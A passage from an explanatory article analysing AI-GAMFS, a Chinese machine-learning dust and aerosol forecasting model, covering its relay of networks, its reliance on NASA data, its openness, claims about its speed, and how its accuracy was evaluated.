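The team trained four networks in this way, to forecast 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours ahead. Each has about 1.2 billion parameters. Training each one took 80 passes through the training data and about ten days on eight Nvidia L40 data-centre graphics processors, or about 320 processor-days for all four. To discourage the networks from memorising the training data, the program switched off a random 15% of their internal values at a time, a technique called dropout.

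Gui and colleagues consider 120,000 snapshots a small training set, and they think the shortage probably helps explain why AI-GAMFS forecasts wind and temperature less accurately than NASA's GEOS-FP. Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model from 2023, was trained on about 340,000. There are far fewer useful examples of dust storms, because snapshots three hours apart mostly show the same weather. At the recent average of 13 dust events a year in China, 42 years would contain about 550, only a minority of them severe.

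### The relay

A five-day forecast needs many runs of a network, and each run starts from the imperfect output of the one before, so errors build up. The networks do not learn to handle this in training, where they always start from a real MERRA-2 snapshot and predict a single step.

The team's remedy is to use the longest steps possible. To reach a given lead time, the program uses the 12-hour network as often as it fits, then covers the remainder with the 9-, 6- or 3-hour network. Gui and colleagues took the idea from Pangu-Weather and write it like this:

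X = F₃ᵃ(F₆ᵇ(F₉ᶜ(F₁₂ᵈ(X₀))))

X₀ is the starting snapshot, X is the forecast, F₁₂ is one run of the 12-hour network, and the small letters count the runs of each network. For a forecast 21 hours ahead, the program runs the 12-hour network once and the 9-hour network once, so c and d are 1 and the others are 0. For a forecast 120 hours ahead, it runs the 12-hour network ten times. With the 3-hour network alone, the 21-hour forecast would take 7 runs and the 120-hour forecast would take 40.

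| Lead time | Runs with the 3-hour network alone | Runs in the relay | Steps in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 21 hours | 7 | 2 | 12 + 9 |
| 72 hours | 24 | 6 | 6 × 12 |
| 117 hours | 39 | 10 | 9 × 12, then 9 |
| 120 hours | 40 | 10 | 10 × 12 |

A relay helps only if one long step adds less error than the short steps it replaces. As an invented example, suppose each 3-hour step increases the error by 2%. After 40 steps, the error is 2.2 times its original size. A 12-hour step is harder to predict, so suppose each one increases the error by 5%. After ten steps, the error is only 1.6 times the original. If each long step increased the error by more than about 8%, the short steps would be more accurate.

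A complete five-day forecast consists of 40 snapshots, one every three hours. The relay keeps each snapshot within ten runs of the start, but it does not necessarily reduce the total amount of calculation. If the program stores the results for 12 hours, 24 hours and so on, it can reach each remaining snapshot with one extra run. That makes 40 runs in all, the same number the 3-hour network would need alone. Gui and colleagues say that the relay reduces efficiency somewhat, although the whole forecast still takes less than a minute.

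They tested four versions on every day of 2022, using MERRA-2 as the correct answer. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Cells near the poles counted for less because they are smaller. Up to 24 hours ahead, the four versions performed about equally well. After that, the full relay was the most accurate for nearly all of the 12 aerosol quantities.

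| Networks in use | Runs to reach 120 hours | How much lower the full relay's RMSE is at 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3-hour | 40 | 15.1% |
| 3- and 6-hour | 20 | 5.6% |
| 3-, 6- and 9-hour | 14 | 3.2% |
| 3-, 6-, 9- and 12-hour | 10 | (full relay) |

These are typical values across the aerosol quantities, not results for dust alone. They imply that adding the 6-hour network to the 3-hour one cut the error by about 10%, and that each further network cut it by about 3%. Gui and colleagues note that the benefit levels off as they add networks.

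The 21-hour forecast comes from the 9-hour network and the 24-hour forecast from the 12-hour network, with both networks starting from the 12-hour result. Nothing in the relay makes the two forecasts agree, so a plume could shift or change strength between them in a way that real dust would not. The published error figures average over whole maps and would not reveal this. It would matter most to a forecaster who wants to know the hour when dust will arrive.

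### What the model takes from physics-based systems

AI-GAMFS replaces the forecasting step of a traditional system, but still relies on NASA to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. It uses NASA's MERRA-2 data in training and GEOS-FP data in daily use.

MERRA-2 and GEOS-FP both use the same physics-based model, NASA's Goddard Earth Observing System, in the same configuration. Its GOCART component simulates dust, sulfate, soot, organic carbon and sea salt. Because of this shared origin, both datasets contain the same 54 quantities, so a network trained on MERRA-2 can also work with GEOS-FP data. The team only has to convert the GEOS-FP data from a grid with cells of about 25 kilometres to AI-GAMFS's coarser grid.

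Much of what the network learned about dust came from the calculations of another model, GOCART. Satellite measurements of optical depth help NASA correct the estimated total amount of aerosol in the air, but they don't show how much of it is dust near the ground. The values for surface dust therefore depend heavily on GOCART, and AI-GAMFS can reproduce its errors.

Live forecasts have to start from a substitute for MERRA-2 because NASA releases MERRA-2 after a delay. Gui and colleagues tested the effect of this substitution by running forecasts for East Asia in 2023 from both sources. Dust forecasts that started from MERRA-2 were more accurate for the first 48 hours, and after that the two sets performed about the same. Part of the early difference comes from the test itself, which measured accuracy against MERRA-2 and so favored the forecasts that started from it. The later similarity is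 expected because by then a forecast depends more on dust that was still on the ground at the start.

GEOS-FP provides suitable analyses for eight times each day, and the China Meteorological Administration says AI-GAMFS can produce eight forecasts a day. Gui and colleagues write that physics-based aerosol systems usually produce no more than two. More frequent forecasts let forecasters use newer information, but the schedule depends on NASA's data arriving on time. If NASA stopped publishing GEOS-FP, the Chinese team would have to adapt the model to another analysis before making new forecasts.

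### What does "coupled" mean in this model?

Gui Ke told Xinhua that the AI links particles with temperature, wind and pressure "as a unified whole". This means the same network processes all 54 maps together, so any part of the forecast can depend on any part of the input.

AI-GAMFS relies on statistical links between weather and dust. Unlike a physics-based model, it has no wind threshold or formula for dust emission. In the training data, strong northwesterly winds over the Gobi in spring often came shortly before high dust values, and the model's parameters reflect that pattern. They may also reflect correlations that are not causal. For example, cold fronts often bring both dry air and dust, so the network might forecast more dust when the air is dry, even when the wind is too weak to lift any.

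The training data contain the results of physical formulas, because GOCART calculates emissions from wind and soil conditions. AI-GAMFS has learned to approximate those results without using the formulas. This may be enough in familiar conditions, but it is less certain to work when wind, soil and plant cover combine in ways that were rare between 1980 and 2021.

The network also has no rule that conserves mass. In a physics-based model, the total amount of dust in the air changes only through emission and removal, but in the network's forecasts dust could appear or disappear without a physical reason. The training penalises this only when it makes the output differ from MERRA-2. Users could not easily check for it, because the model does not forecast how much dust rises or settles.

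The temperatures and winds in MERRA-2 reflect some of dust's effect on weather, because MERRA-2 includes the influence of aerosols on sunlight and heat. The preprint does not test whether the network has learned this effect.

There is better, though indirect, evidence that the network has learned how weather affects particles. In July and August 2024, AI-GAMFS forecast wind less accurately than GEOS-FP, and its wind forecasts worsened beyond two days. At longer lead times, it beat GEOS-FP on every aerosol quantity except the two for sea salt, which enters the air when wind whips up the sea. Gui and colleagues attribute the weak sea-salt forecasts to the wind errors, and suggest that better forecasts of humidity and rain helped with the other aerosols. The wind explanation is plausible, but dust also depends strongly on wind and did not show the same weakness.

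Science & Technology Review goes further, reporting that the model learned that certain humid conditions speed up sulfate formation and that changes in rainfall determine how efficiently rain removes particles. Atmospheric scientists had long known of both effects, and the preprint describes no experiment that isolates either of them inside the network. The Science & Technology Review article also warns that AI models may produce results that are statistically reasonable but physically distorted, particularly in new kinds of extreme weather.

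A fairly simple, direct test would be to remove the dust from one starting snapshot and run the forecast again. If the temperatures under the former plume changed by a realistic amount, the network would have learned something about how dust blocks sunlight. A researcher could also strengthen the wind over the Gobi in small steps to see whether dust begins to rise sharply at some point, as it does in nature. Anyone who can run the model could try these tests, which is one reason the model's openness matters.

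### Is the model fully open?

Xinhua described AI-GAMFS as "fully open-sourced in line with international standards". The project's user guide, *AI-driven Global Aerosol-Meteorology Forecasting System (AI-GAMFS)*, supports a large part of that claim. It links to the code on GitHub and to the four trained networks, which users can download from Zenodo, Hugging Face or the Chinese service Baidu Netdisk. A script then fetches the GEOS-FP data and produces a forecast. The team also provides sample data so that users can check that everything works.

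Each network is a 4.85-gigabyte file. This matches the preprint's figure of 1.2 billion parameters, which would take up 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, so the team appears to have released the full networks rather than a smaller demonstration version. However, the guide cites the 2024 preprint, so the files may differ from the version evaluated in the Nature article.

The guide explains how to run the model but not how to train it. MERRA-2 is public and the preprint describes the main settings, so another group could try to rebuild the networks. It would have to write the training program or get it from the team, and would need similar computing power. The file names label the networks as "traced", a format that stores a network's calculations in a fixed form, which is convenient for making forecasts but less so for changing the design.

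The guide doesn't mention a licence either, though one may exist elsewhere in the project's files. A licence sets out whether others may modify the model, redistribute it or use it commercially. For comparison, when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) published the trained network for its own AI weather model on Hugging Face, it stated the terms of use in the announcement, *First AIFS model weights are now open*. It had already shared code and research.

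On this evidence, anyone can run AI-GAMFS, but the guide does not show that it is "fully open-sourced". The release also covers only the global model. The guide lists no files for the 5-kilometre maps that the Lanzhou institute makes for the northwest, so outsiders cannot use the release to reproduce or check those maps.

Che Huizheng told Hu and Ma that dust forecasts can now run on "a standard desktop computer". According to the guide, the model needs an ordinary multi-core processor, and a graphics processor is optional. However, the guide also lists a requirement of more than 26 gigabytes of graphics memory, including memory that the graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer. Many office computers have less memory than that in total. A well-equipped desktop would be enough, which is still a very modest requirement for a global aerosol forecast. A weather service without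 a supercomputer would also need an internet connection good enough to download NASA's analysis for every run.

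## What does "over 100 times faster" measure?

The figure compares how long two programs take to calculate one forecast once each has a starting analysis. The claim is plausible against NASA's physics-based model, which has needed about 75 minutes for a five-day forecast, 125 times as long as the AI model's 36 seconds. It does not hold against every leading system, because the European Copernicus forecast takes only about 17 minutes, or 28 times as long as the AI model.

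Speed can refer to the time a forecast takes to run, the computing equipment it uses, or the time between the observations and the public warning. AI-GAMFS probably reduces equipment use more than running time, and it shortens the time from observations to warning by much less than a factor of 100.

### The published times

People's Daily and Xinhua give 36 seconds for a global forecast. In the 2024 preprint, Gui and colleagues give about 39 seconds on a single Nvidia L40 graphics processor (GPU), or roughly one second for each of the forecast's 40 snapshots. The abstract of the Nature article, *Advancing operational global aerosol forecasting with machine learning*, rounds this to "1 minute", and Science & Technology Review gives 39 to 60 seconds. These differences are too small to matter to a forecaster.

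The traditional model's running time matters far more. A hundred times 36 seconds is one hour. People's Daily says traditional models need "several hours" for a global run. Three hours would make the ratio 300, and five would make it 500, so "over 100" is a cautious summary of the newspaper's numbers. However, neither People's Daily nor Xinhua specifies the traditional model, the computer it ran on or the size of its grid cells.

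The preprint does not make clear what "over 100 times faster" measures. Gui and colleagues write that AI-GAMFS is "several orders of magnitude" faster than NASA's GEOS-FP forecasts and cuts computing costs by "an order of magnitude", but they give no running time for GEOS-FP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" should mean at least 1,000 times faster. At that ratio, GEOS-FP would take almost 11 hours, far longer than the running times NASA gives.

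### What the traditional model could be

*Can the compute capacity at NASA keep pace with science demands?* (Putman, Duffy and colleagues, 2018) reports a ten-day forecast in 2.5 hours on 5,400 processor cores, using the Goddard Earth Observing System (GEOS), the model behind NASA's GEOS-FP. A core is the part of a chip that works through one stream of instructions. A table in *the Goddard Earth Observing System model* (Putman, Arnold and colleagues) lists how many days of weather GEOS can simulate per day of computing on different grids. *AIFS-COMPO* (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of roughly 1,000 seconds for a five-day Copernicus forecast.

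The table converts these figures to five-day forecasts, assuming that each forecast day takes equally long to calculate.

| Physics-based run | Processors | Time for five days | Multiple of 36 seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus forecast, about 40 km | 8,000 CPUs | 17 minutes | 28 | Harder and colleagues |
| GEOS, 26 km | 1,872 cores | 40 minutes | 67 | Putman, Arnold and colleagues |
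| GEOS, 12 km | 5,400 cores | 75 minutes | 125 | Putman, Duffy and colleagues |
| GEOS, 13 km | 4,068 cores | 2 hours | 200 | Putman, Arnold and colleagues |
| GEOS, 12–13 km | 1,536 cores | 2.2 hours | 222 | Putman, Duffy and colleagues |

GEOS is a reasonable candidate for the baseline because the preprint compares speeds with GEOS-FP, and the ratio is between 125 and 222 on the finest GEOS grids considered here. The Copernicus forecast is an equally reasonable candidate because Gui and colleagues use it as a benchmark for accuracy, but "over 100 times faster" is wrong when the comparison is with that system.

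A physics-based model's running time depends on how many cores a forecasting centre gives it. GEOS would take about 4.4 hours to forecast ten days with 1,536 cores, and it took 2.5 hours with 5,400. The two runs were not identical, but they show that adding cores shortens the run with diminishing returns, because the cores spend more time exchanging data. Centres usually add cores until the forecast is fast enough for their schedule. GFDL, a US government laboratory that develops weather and climate models, cites a requirement of 8.5 minutes per forecast day for a new American global weather model. At that speed, a five-day forecast would take 42.5 minutes, or 71 times as long as AI-GAMFS takes, however many cores the model needed.

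Aerosols take up much of the computing time in GEOS. In the run on 1,536 cores, chemistry and the transport of extra substances took 6,655 of 15,990 seconds, or 42%. The American weather model GFS, which shares GEOS's code for air motion but has no comparable aerosol calculation, took only 4,194 seconds on the same number of cores. In the 5,400-core run, GEOS moved 57 substances through the air, and aerosols took more than a quarter of the time. An AI model avoids most of this extra computing time, because adding 12 aerosol maps to 42 weather maps adds little to the size of the network.

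### How much computing does the AI save?

ECMWF's figures allow a better comparison than the Chinese reports do because they include the hardware used by both models. Its AI model, AIFS-COMPO, produces a five-day global forecast in 50 seconds on one GPU. The physics-based model behind the Copernicus forecast takes roughly 1,000 seconds on 8,000 CPUs (general-purpose processors). The AI model is therefore about 20 times faster, and the saving in hardware is much larger, from 8,000 CPUs to one GPU.

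Multiplying the number of processors by seconds gives 8 million CPU-seconds against 50 GPU-seconds, but the ratio of 160,000 means very little because a GPU can do far more of some kinds of work per second than a CPU. A GPU has thousands of simple units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and neural networks consist mostly of such operations. Physics-based models also contain many calculations that branch, for example when a cloud forms in one box but not in the next, and CPUs handle these better.

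The number of CPU cores that one GPU can match depends on the calculation. In an old NASA test, Putman, Duffy and colleagues compared one GPU with 16 CPU cores on different parts of the GEOS model. The GPU finished one radiation calculation in 29 seconds, while the cores took 102. For clouds, the GPU took 55 seconds and the cores took 15. The GPU therefore matched about 56 cores for radiation but only four or five for clouds. "CPU" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a whole chip or a single core, and the server chips that NASA was adding in 2018 had 20 cores each.

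A cautious estimate still leaves a saving of about 20 times. If one modern GPU does the work of 1,000 CPUs, the ratio falls from 160,000 to 160. The physics-based model also uses a finer grid, with cells about 40 kilometres wide compared with about 80 for AIFS-COMPO. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually means halving the time step, so the finer grid takes about eight times the work. Dividing 160 by eight gives 20. The GPU figure is a guess, so this is only an illustration. The electricity used by each run would be a better unit, but neither Harder and colleagues nor Gui and colleagues report it.

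### Would a coarser physics-based model be as fast?

AI-GAMFS uses grid cells about 50 kilometres wide, while GEOS-FP uses cells about 12.5 kilometres wide. Much of the apparent speed-up could therefore come from the coarser grid rather than from AI.

In the table by Putman, Arnold and colleagues, a five-day GEOS forecast on the 13-kilometre grid uses 4,068 cores for two hours, or 8,136 core-hours. On the 26-kilometre grid it uses 1,248 core-hours, about 6.5 times fewer. If doubling the grid spacing again, to about 50 kilometres, cut the computing by a factor of 6.5 to eight, the forecast would need 150 to 200 core-hours. A centre could finish that in 30 to 40 minutes on 300 cores, or in a little under two hours on 100. AI-GAMFS would be 50 to 65 times faster than the 300-core run and up to about 190 times faster than the 100-core run. If the runs in the table left out aerosols, the physics-based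 forecasts would take longer, though probably less than twice as long.

NASA has run such a model on just 100 cores. Its 2016 slides on its seasonal forecasting system describe the model, a 50-kilometre version of GEOS with 72 layers, an ocean and the same GOCART aerosol component. The slides give 800 cores for a 25-kilometre version, which matches the rule of eight.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Science & Technology Review, which reports that physics-based models at the same resolution as AI-GAMFS usually need hundreds of computing nodes for several hours. A node is one computer in a cluster. Those in NASA's cluster had 28 or 40 cores each, so 100 cores would fill at most four nodes. The magazine credits Xinhua, Nature and two other sources for its article, but does not say where this claim comes from. The magazine's description fits GEOS at 12 kilometres much better than GEOS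 at 50 kilometres.

GEOS and AI-GAMFS also differ in their vertical detail and time steps. GEOS calculates the air in 72 layers, while AI-GAMFS has nine levels of weather and no heights for its aerosols. With 13-kilometre cells, GEOS updates processes such as cloud and turbulence every 225 seconds, or 1,920 times in a five-day forecast. AI-GAMFS needs about 40 runs of its networks. The longer steps are a real advantage of the AI method, but the missing layers save computation by giving the user less information. For example, a pilot cannot use AI-GAMFS to find out how high the dust reaches.

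### What the 36 seconds leave out

The 36 seconds cover only the forecast run. Several other steps come before and after it:

- **The starting analysis.** NASA describes in *NASA Global Weather Forecasting Jumps Forward* how GEOS-FP takes in 4 million observations every six hours. After an upgrade in 2017, the central model and the assimilation ran on 5,600 cores, with up to 2,800 more for a set of parallel forecasts that help estimate errors.
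- **Download and conversion.** The user fetches the analysis over the internet and converts it to AI-GAMFS's grid.
- **Downscaling.** Staff in Lanzhou make the 5-kilometre maps for the northwest.
- **Forecasters' work.** People compare the result with other models, apply their knowledge of local weather and decide what to publish.
- **Training.** The four networks took about 320 GPU-days.

The first omission is fair when comparing two forecast models, since a physics-based model also needs an analysis. It is less fair to conclude that AI-GAMFS has made supercomputers unnecessary. A weather service can run it on one GPU because NASA uses thousands of cores several times a day to produce the analysis it needs.

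This also makes the service depend on GEOS-FP, which NASA runs mainly to support its own field campaigns and science, according to *GEOS Near-Real Time Data Products*. NASA describes the forecasts as experimental and does not recommend them for uses other than research. AI-GAMFS uses only the analyses, not the forecasts, but a national warning service would normally want a firmer commitment from its supplier.

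Training is the one step that a physics-based model does not need. The 320 GPU-days of training equal about 27.6 million GPU-seconds, enough for roughly 700,000 forecasts at 39 seconds each, or more than 240 years of forecasts at eight a day. Spread over one year of forecasts, training adds about 2.6 GPU-hours to each. Science & Technology Review mentions only ten days on eight GPUs, which is the preprint's figure for one of the four networks. ECMWF needed less for AIFS-COMPO, about five days on 16 GPUs, or 80 GPU-days.

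Training the four networks takes fairly little computing. One server with eight GPUs could do it in 40 days, and the team repeats the training only for a new version. Physics-based models also took scientists decades to develop, and nobody counts that work in their running times either.

### More forecasts each day

Frequent updates are the clearest benefit already in use. Hu and Ma report that AI-GAMFS made its full eight forecasts a day in the Lanzhou trial. All eight take less than five minutes of computing. Traditional models make two to four forecasts a day according to People's Daily, and no more than two according to Gui and colleagues. NASA's practice may explain why these two estimates differ, since it runs GEOS-FP every six hours but starts its five- and ten-day forecasts only twice a day.

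If a new forecast is issued every 12 hours, the latest one starts from a state that is on average six hours older than it would be with continuous forecasts. If one is issued every three hours, the average falls to 1.5 hours. The more recent starting state could help when a cyclone is moving faster than the morning forecast predicted.

The gain may be smaller in practice, because NASA takes in observations every six hours and AI-GAMFS starts a forecast every three hours. Two successive forecasts may draw on the same batch of observations, in which case the second contains little new information, however fast the model runs. Running time alone also doesn't explain why other centres forecast less often. Copernicus publishes its forecast only twice a day, although each run takes about 17 minutes.

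Low hardware requirements also help the provincial weather services that already use the model. Hu and Ma say similar tools could help in Central Asia, North Africa and the Middle East, but they don't name any weather service there that has adopted one.

### Ensembles and longer forecasts

A fast model could also produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. If 35 of 50 forecasts predict dust in Lanzhou on Thursday, forecasters can put the chance at roughly 70%, provided past ensembles have been reliable. A single forecast gives only a yes or a no. Fifty runs of AI-GAMFS would take 30 minutes on one GPU, or three minutes on ten.

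Ensemble forecasting remains a possibility for AI-GAMFS. Gui and colleagues describe and test only single forecasts, and the June reports mention no ensemble. Harder and colleagues also leave an ensemble version of AIFS-COMPO to future work. They call ensembles "computationally prohibitive" for today's physics-based forecasts of aerosols and gases. That is too sweeping for dust alone. Gui and colleagues cite work on an ensemble version of South Korea's ADAM3 dust model, and NASA's 50-kilometre seasonal system, which includes aerosols, produced 31 forecasts a month. The computing power required is a much greater obstacle for a global model with fine cells and full chemistry.

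A good ensemble needs more than speed, because its members have to differ in the ways that real forecasts go wrong. Soil moisture is one of the largest sources of error in dust forecasts, but AI-GAMFS does not take it as an input. Its operators could therefore vary the wind and the dust already in the air, but not the soil moisture in the Gobi.

Longer forecasts are another option. A ten-day run of AI-GAMFS would take little more than a minute, but the team offers five days. Harder and colleagues ran AIFS-COMPO for ten days and found that it captured the growth of the 2024 Antarctic ozone hole about as well as a five-day physics-based forecast. But the ozone hole is vast and develops over weeks, while a dust storm can form in an afternoon, so this result is little evidence of how well AI can forecast dust ten days ahead. Computing time is not the main barrier to longer forecasts, since NASA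 already makes ten-day forecasts with GEOS.

### Why people do not get hours of extra warning

A faster run can make a warning earlier by at most the run time it saves. Replacing a 75-minute run with a 36-second one makes the forecast available about 74 minutes sooner. Replacing the Copernicus run would save about 16 minutes.

The other steps in producing a forecast take as long as before. Spire's *forecast availability*, a guide from a company that sells weather data, describes these steps for global forecasts: hours of collecting observations, a shorter wait for the data to arrive, and then assimilation. Suppose, as an invented example, that these steps take four hours, a physics-based run takes 2.5 hours, and downscaling and forecasters' checks take one hour. The warning then goes out 7.5 hours after the observations. An AI model that completes the run 250 times faster cuts this to about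 five hours, which makes the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

Those hours matter more the closer the dust is. For a storm three days off, 2.5 hours is about 3% of the available time, and few travellers would act differently. For a plume that will reach a city in six hours, it is more than 40%. Fast runs are therefore most valuable when dust is already moving and forecasters want to correct its expected arrival time.

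The late-November dust event that Hu and Ma describe involved both kinds of forecast. They report that the AI model picked up signs of it two to three days ahead, and that an update early on 22 November closely matched observations on the ground. Speed helped with the update. The earlier signal depended on the model correctly predicting, from the weather two or three days before, that wind would raise dust in Xinjiang. A slower model with the same skill would have given the same signal only an hour or two later.

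## How accurate are the forecasts?

In its developers' tests, AI-GAMFS forecast East Asian dust more accurately than five physics-based models. But those tests compared the forecasts with NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis, not with measurements of dust, so they show how well the model predicts MERRA-2. The abstract of the Nature article claims only "comparable dust forecasting skill" to NASA's GEOS-FP forecast. No outside group appears to have published scores for AI-GAMFS from the 2025 or 2026 dust season.

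### Three ways to score a forecast

Gui and colleagues use two measures in their preprint, spatial correlation and RMSE. Spatial correlation, R, shows how closely the pattern on a forecast map matches the pattern on a reference map:

R = Σ(f − F)(x − X) / √(Σ(f − F)² × Σ(x − X)²)

Here f is the forecast for one cell, x is the reference value for the same cell, and F and X are the averages of the two maps. R is 1 when the patterns match exactly and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. R doesn't measure the overall amount of dust, so a forecast with half the correct amount in every cell still has an R of 1.

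RMSE does depend on strength:

RMSE = √(Σw(f − x)² / N)

N is the number of cells, and w is a weight that gives the small cells near the poles less influence. The formula squares each error, so one cell that is wrong by 1,000 micrograms adds as much as 100 cells that are each wrong by 100, and a few storms can determine the result for a whole region.

The threat score, which Zhou and colleagues used on CUACE/Dust, depends on a threshold that separates dust from no dust:

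threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The three measures can disagree. In an invented example, one cell in a row of ten map cells has 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, and the others have none.

| Forecast | RMSE | R | Threat score at 400 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength storm, one cell off | 447 | −0.11 | 0 |
| No storm | 316 | undefined | 0 |
| Half strength, over the right cell and the next | 224 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
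| Half strength, right cell only | 158 | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster would learn more from the first forecast than from the second, yet the first has the worst RMSE because RMSE counts its error twice, once for the dust it missed and once for the dust it wrongly predicted. At a threshold of 800 micrograms, all four forecasts would have a threat score of 0, so a threat score means little unless the threshold is given with it.

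Real forecasts contain the same kind of error. *OmniPMNet* (2026), a paper on an AI system for forecasting PM10, examines a Mongolian dust storm that crossed northern China in late March 2024. The Copernicus forecast captured the broad belt of dust but put the highest concentrations in the wrong places and spread them too widely.

The preprint gives no threat scores for AI-GAMFS, so its results describe the average quality of the maps, not how often the model correctly predicted whether a storm would come.

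### Why "more than ten events" is not an accuracy rate

Duan Haixia's statement that the Lanzhou institute forecast more than ten large dust events fairly accurately gives a number of hits and nothing else. These three invented records all have 11 hits:

| Record | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Events caught | Alarms that were false | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 1 | 92% | 8% | 0.85 |
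| B | 11 | 1 | 22 | 92% | 67% | 0.32 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 1 | 55% | 8% | 0.52 |

Official counts of about 12 events for the period make record C unlikely, provided Duan counted the same way. The counts can't be used to tell whether A or B is more likely, because nobody has published the number of false alarms.

Dust forecasts can produce many false alarms. *OmniPMNet* scored forecasts of PM10 above 250 micrograms per cubic metre over northern China throughout 2024. More than 80% of the Copernicus forecast's alarms were false, at both short and long lead times, although it kept catching events at lead times where a simpler AI model missed them. A model that forecasts dust very readily will catch most storms but also raise many false alarms.

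The threat score leaves out days when dust was neither forecast nor observed, because counting them as correct can make a useless forecast look accurate. If dust occurred on 24 of 210 days from November to May, someone who never forecast dust would be right on 186 days, or 89% of the time.

### East Asian dust in 2023

The preprint's main dust test covers every day of 2023 in the part of East Asia that all the models forecast. For each day, Gui and colleagues started AI-GAMFS from a GEOS-FP analysis, as is done in daily use. They collected forecasts from the five physics-based models at the Asian dust centre, converted everything to AI-GAMFS's grid and three-hour steps, and compared the results with MERRA-2.

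At 72 hours, AI-GAMFS had an RMSE of 63.2 micrograms per cubic metre for surface dust. The last column of the table gives each rival's approximate error, calculated from that figure and the percentages.

| Rival model | AI-GAMFS's R for dust optical depth, 72 hours | Same, 120 hours | AI-GAMFS's RMSE for surface dust, 72 hours | Rival's implied RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILAM (Finland) | 11.7% higher | 6.0% higher | 38.8% lower | 103 |
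| Copernicus | 17.9% higher | 14.3% higher | not compared | – |
| MASINGAR (Japan) | 34.2% higher | three-day forecast only | 74.7% lower | 250 |
| CUACE/Dust (China) | 106.8% higher | 92.4% higher | 70.4% lower | 214 |
| ADAM (South Korea) | 202.1% higher | 135.9% higher | 46.7% lower | 119 |

AI-GAMFS beat every other model in every comparison, but its largest percentage gains were so large mainly because the other models scored poorly. R cannot exceed 1, so if AI-GAMFS's R was about three times ADAM's, then ADAM's was at most 0.33. The same reasoning puts CUACE/Dust at 0.48 or less. Neither model's three-day dust forecasts looked much like MERRA-2's dust maps.

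AI-GAMFS has a much smaller lead over SILAM and the Copernicus forecast, which are stronger competitors. If its R on the fifth day were 0.70, SILAM's would be 0.66. The surface comparison leaves out Copernicus, the best-known European system, because the team had no surface dust data from it. The preprint therefore doesn't support People's Daily's claim about surface dust when it comes to Copernicus.

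The ranking also depends on the measure. ADAM came last for optical depth but had the second-lowest surface error among the rivals, while MASINGAR was in the middle for optical depth and last at the surface. Part of the reason may be that RMSE penalizes a forecast with too little dust less than one with too much in the wrong place, as the ten-cell example shows.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of model simulations and analysis of error sources*, tested a related Chinese model, a version of CUACE that runs inside a regional weather model. It reproduced the paths, extent and duration of spring dust events well, but it lifted too much dust because it made Mongolian cyclones and cold fronts too strong and the wind near the deserts too fast. If the version in the preprint had the same fault, that would help explain its large error.

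The Chinese comparison is also out of date. The China Meteorological Administration's 2025 dust model has grid cells less than a third as wide as those in the CUACE/Dust forecasts used in the test, so a 70% lead over the old system does not apply to the new one.

Gui and colleagues add one case study of a very large storm in northern China, which the preprint's main text dates to March 2023 and a caption dates to 9 to 13 March 2024. They report that AI-GAMFS reproduced the area and strength of the dust and forecast its increase over the Gobi up to five days ahead, before it had left the ground. Predicting dust before it rises is the hardest part of a dust forecast, so success would be valuable. But the developers chose the storm, and one successful forecast cannot show how often the model predicts storms that never happen.

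### What if MERRA-2 is wrong?

All of these results use MERRA-2 as the standard for accuracy. AI-GAMFS was trained to reproduce MERRA-2, including its errors, but the five systems it was compared with were not.

Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that MERRA-2's surface dust over East Asia has an RMSE of 100 micrograms compared with the real amount. A perfect forecast of the real dust would then have an RMSE of 100 against MERRA-2. AI-GAMFS, at 63.2, would appear more accurate than the perfect forecast, and SILAM, at 103, would appear almost as accurate. This problem arises whenever the reference has large errors and one of the models being compared has learned them.

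MERRA-2's dust data can contain such errors, because observations correct only its total optical depth. *Stratospheric impacts on dust transport and air pollution in West Africa* describes the dust as largely a model product.

Two evaluations over China show that MERRA-2 reproduces the broad pattern of aerosols but not always the amounts. *Evaluation of MERRA-2 Aerosol Optical and Component Properties over China* compared the reanalysis with a network of ground instruments and found correlations for optical depth usually between 0.6 and 0.85. On average, MERRA-2's optical depth was usually too low, by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.293. Its distribution of dust was about right, with a peak near the Taklimakan Desert, but it showed less dust over eastern China than satellite estimates did.

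The other evaluation, *Accuracy assessment of CAMS and MERRA-2 reanalysis PM2.5 and PM10 concentrations*, compared both reanalyses with ground-level measurements from 1,675 Chinese air-quality stations. Both showed patterns similar to the measurements, but their concentrations differed substantially. CAMS, the Copernicus reanalysis, gave values far too high over most regions, especially cities and deserts, while MERRA-2's seasonal and yearly averages were more accurate in some areas.

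That result partly supports the Chinese team's choice of training data, since it suggests that MERRA-2 was better than the European alternative for parts of China. But PM10 includes particles other than dust, and a seasonal average can be right even if every storm in it is too weak. Neither evaluation gives the error for surface dust during storms, which is needed to judge the 63.2 micrograms.

Errors in a reanalysis can reach the forecasts of an AI model trained on it. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science and two other institutions tested this around the Mediterranean in *Correction of CAMS PM10 Reanalysis Improves AI-Based Dust Event Forecast* (2025). At the stations in their study, the Copernicus reanalysis gave an average PM10 of 22 micrograms, while the instruments measured 48. The team used data from 237 stations in Turkey to train a program to predict the reanalysis's errors,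 then applied it to 38 stations in the Balkans, where the average error fell from 26.3 to 14.6 micrograms.

They then trained the same forecasting network twice, once on the original data and once on the corrected data. The second version forecast dust events better on every measure and at every lead time up to 72 hours. The team counted any reading above 50 micrograms as a dust event, and 22% of all readings did exceed it, so many of these were probably ordinary pollution. Even so, the experiment shows that better training data can improve an AI model's forecasts without changing its design. Something similar might work for AI-GAMFS, as China has more than enough PM10 stations to correct MERRA-2's surface values.

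### Total aerosol at 297 ground stations

Gui and colleagues recognised that MERRA-2 might favour their model in a comparison with the Copernicus forecast for total aerosol. They repeated the comparison using measurements from the Aerosol Robotic Network (AERONET), whose instruments around the world measure how much sunlight aerosol blocks. They used data from 297 sites for all of 2023 and matched each forecast with the average of the measurements taken within half an hour of it.

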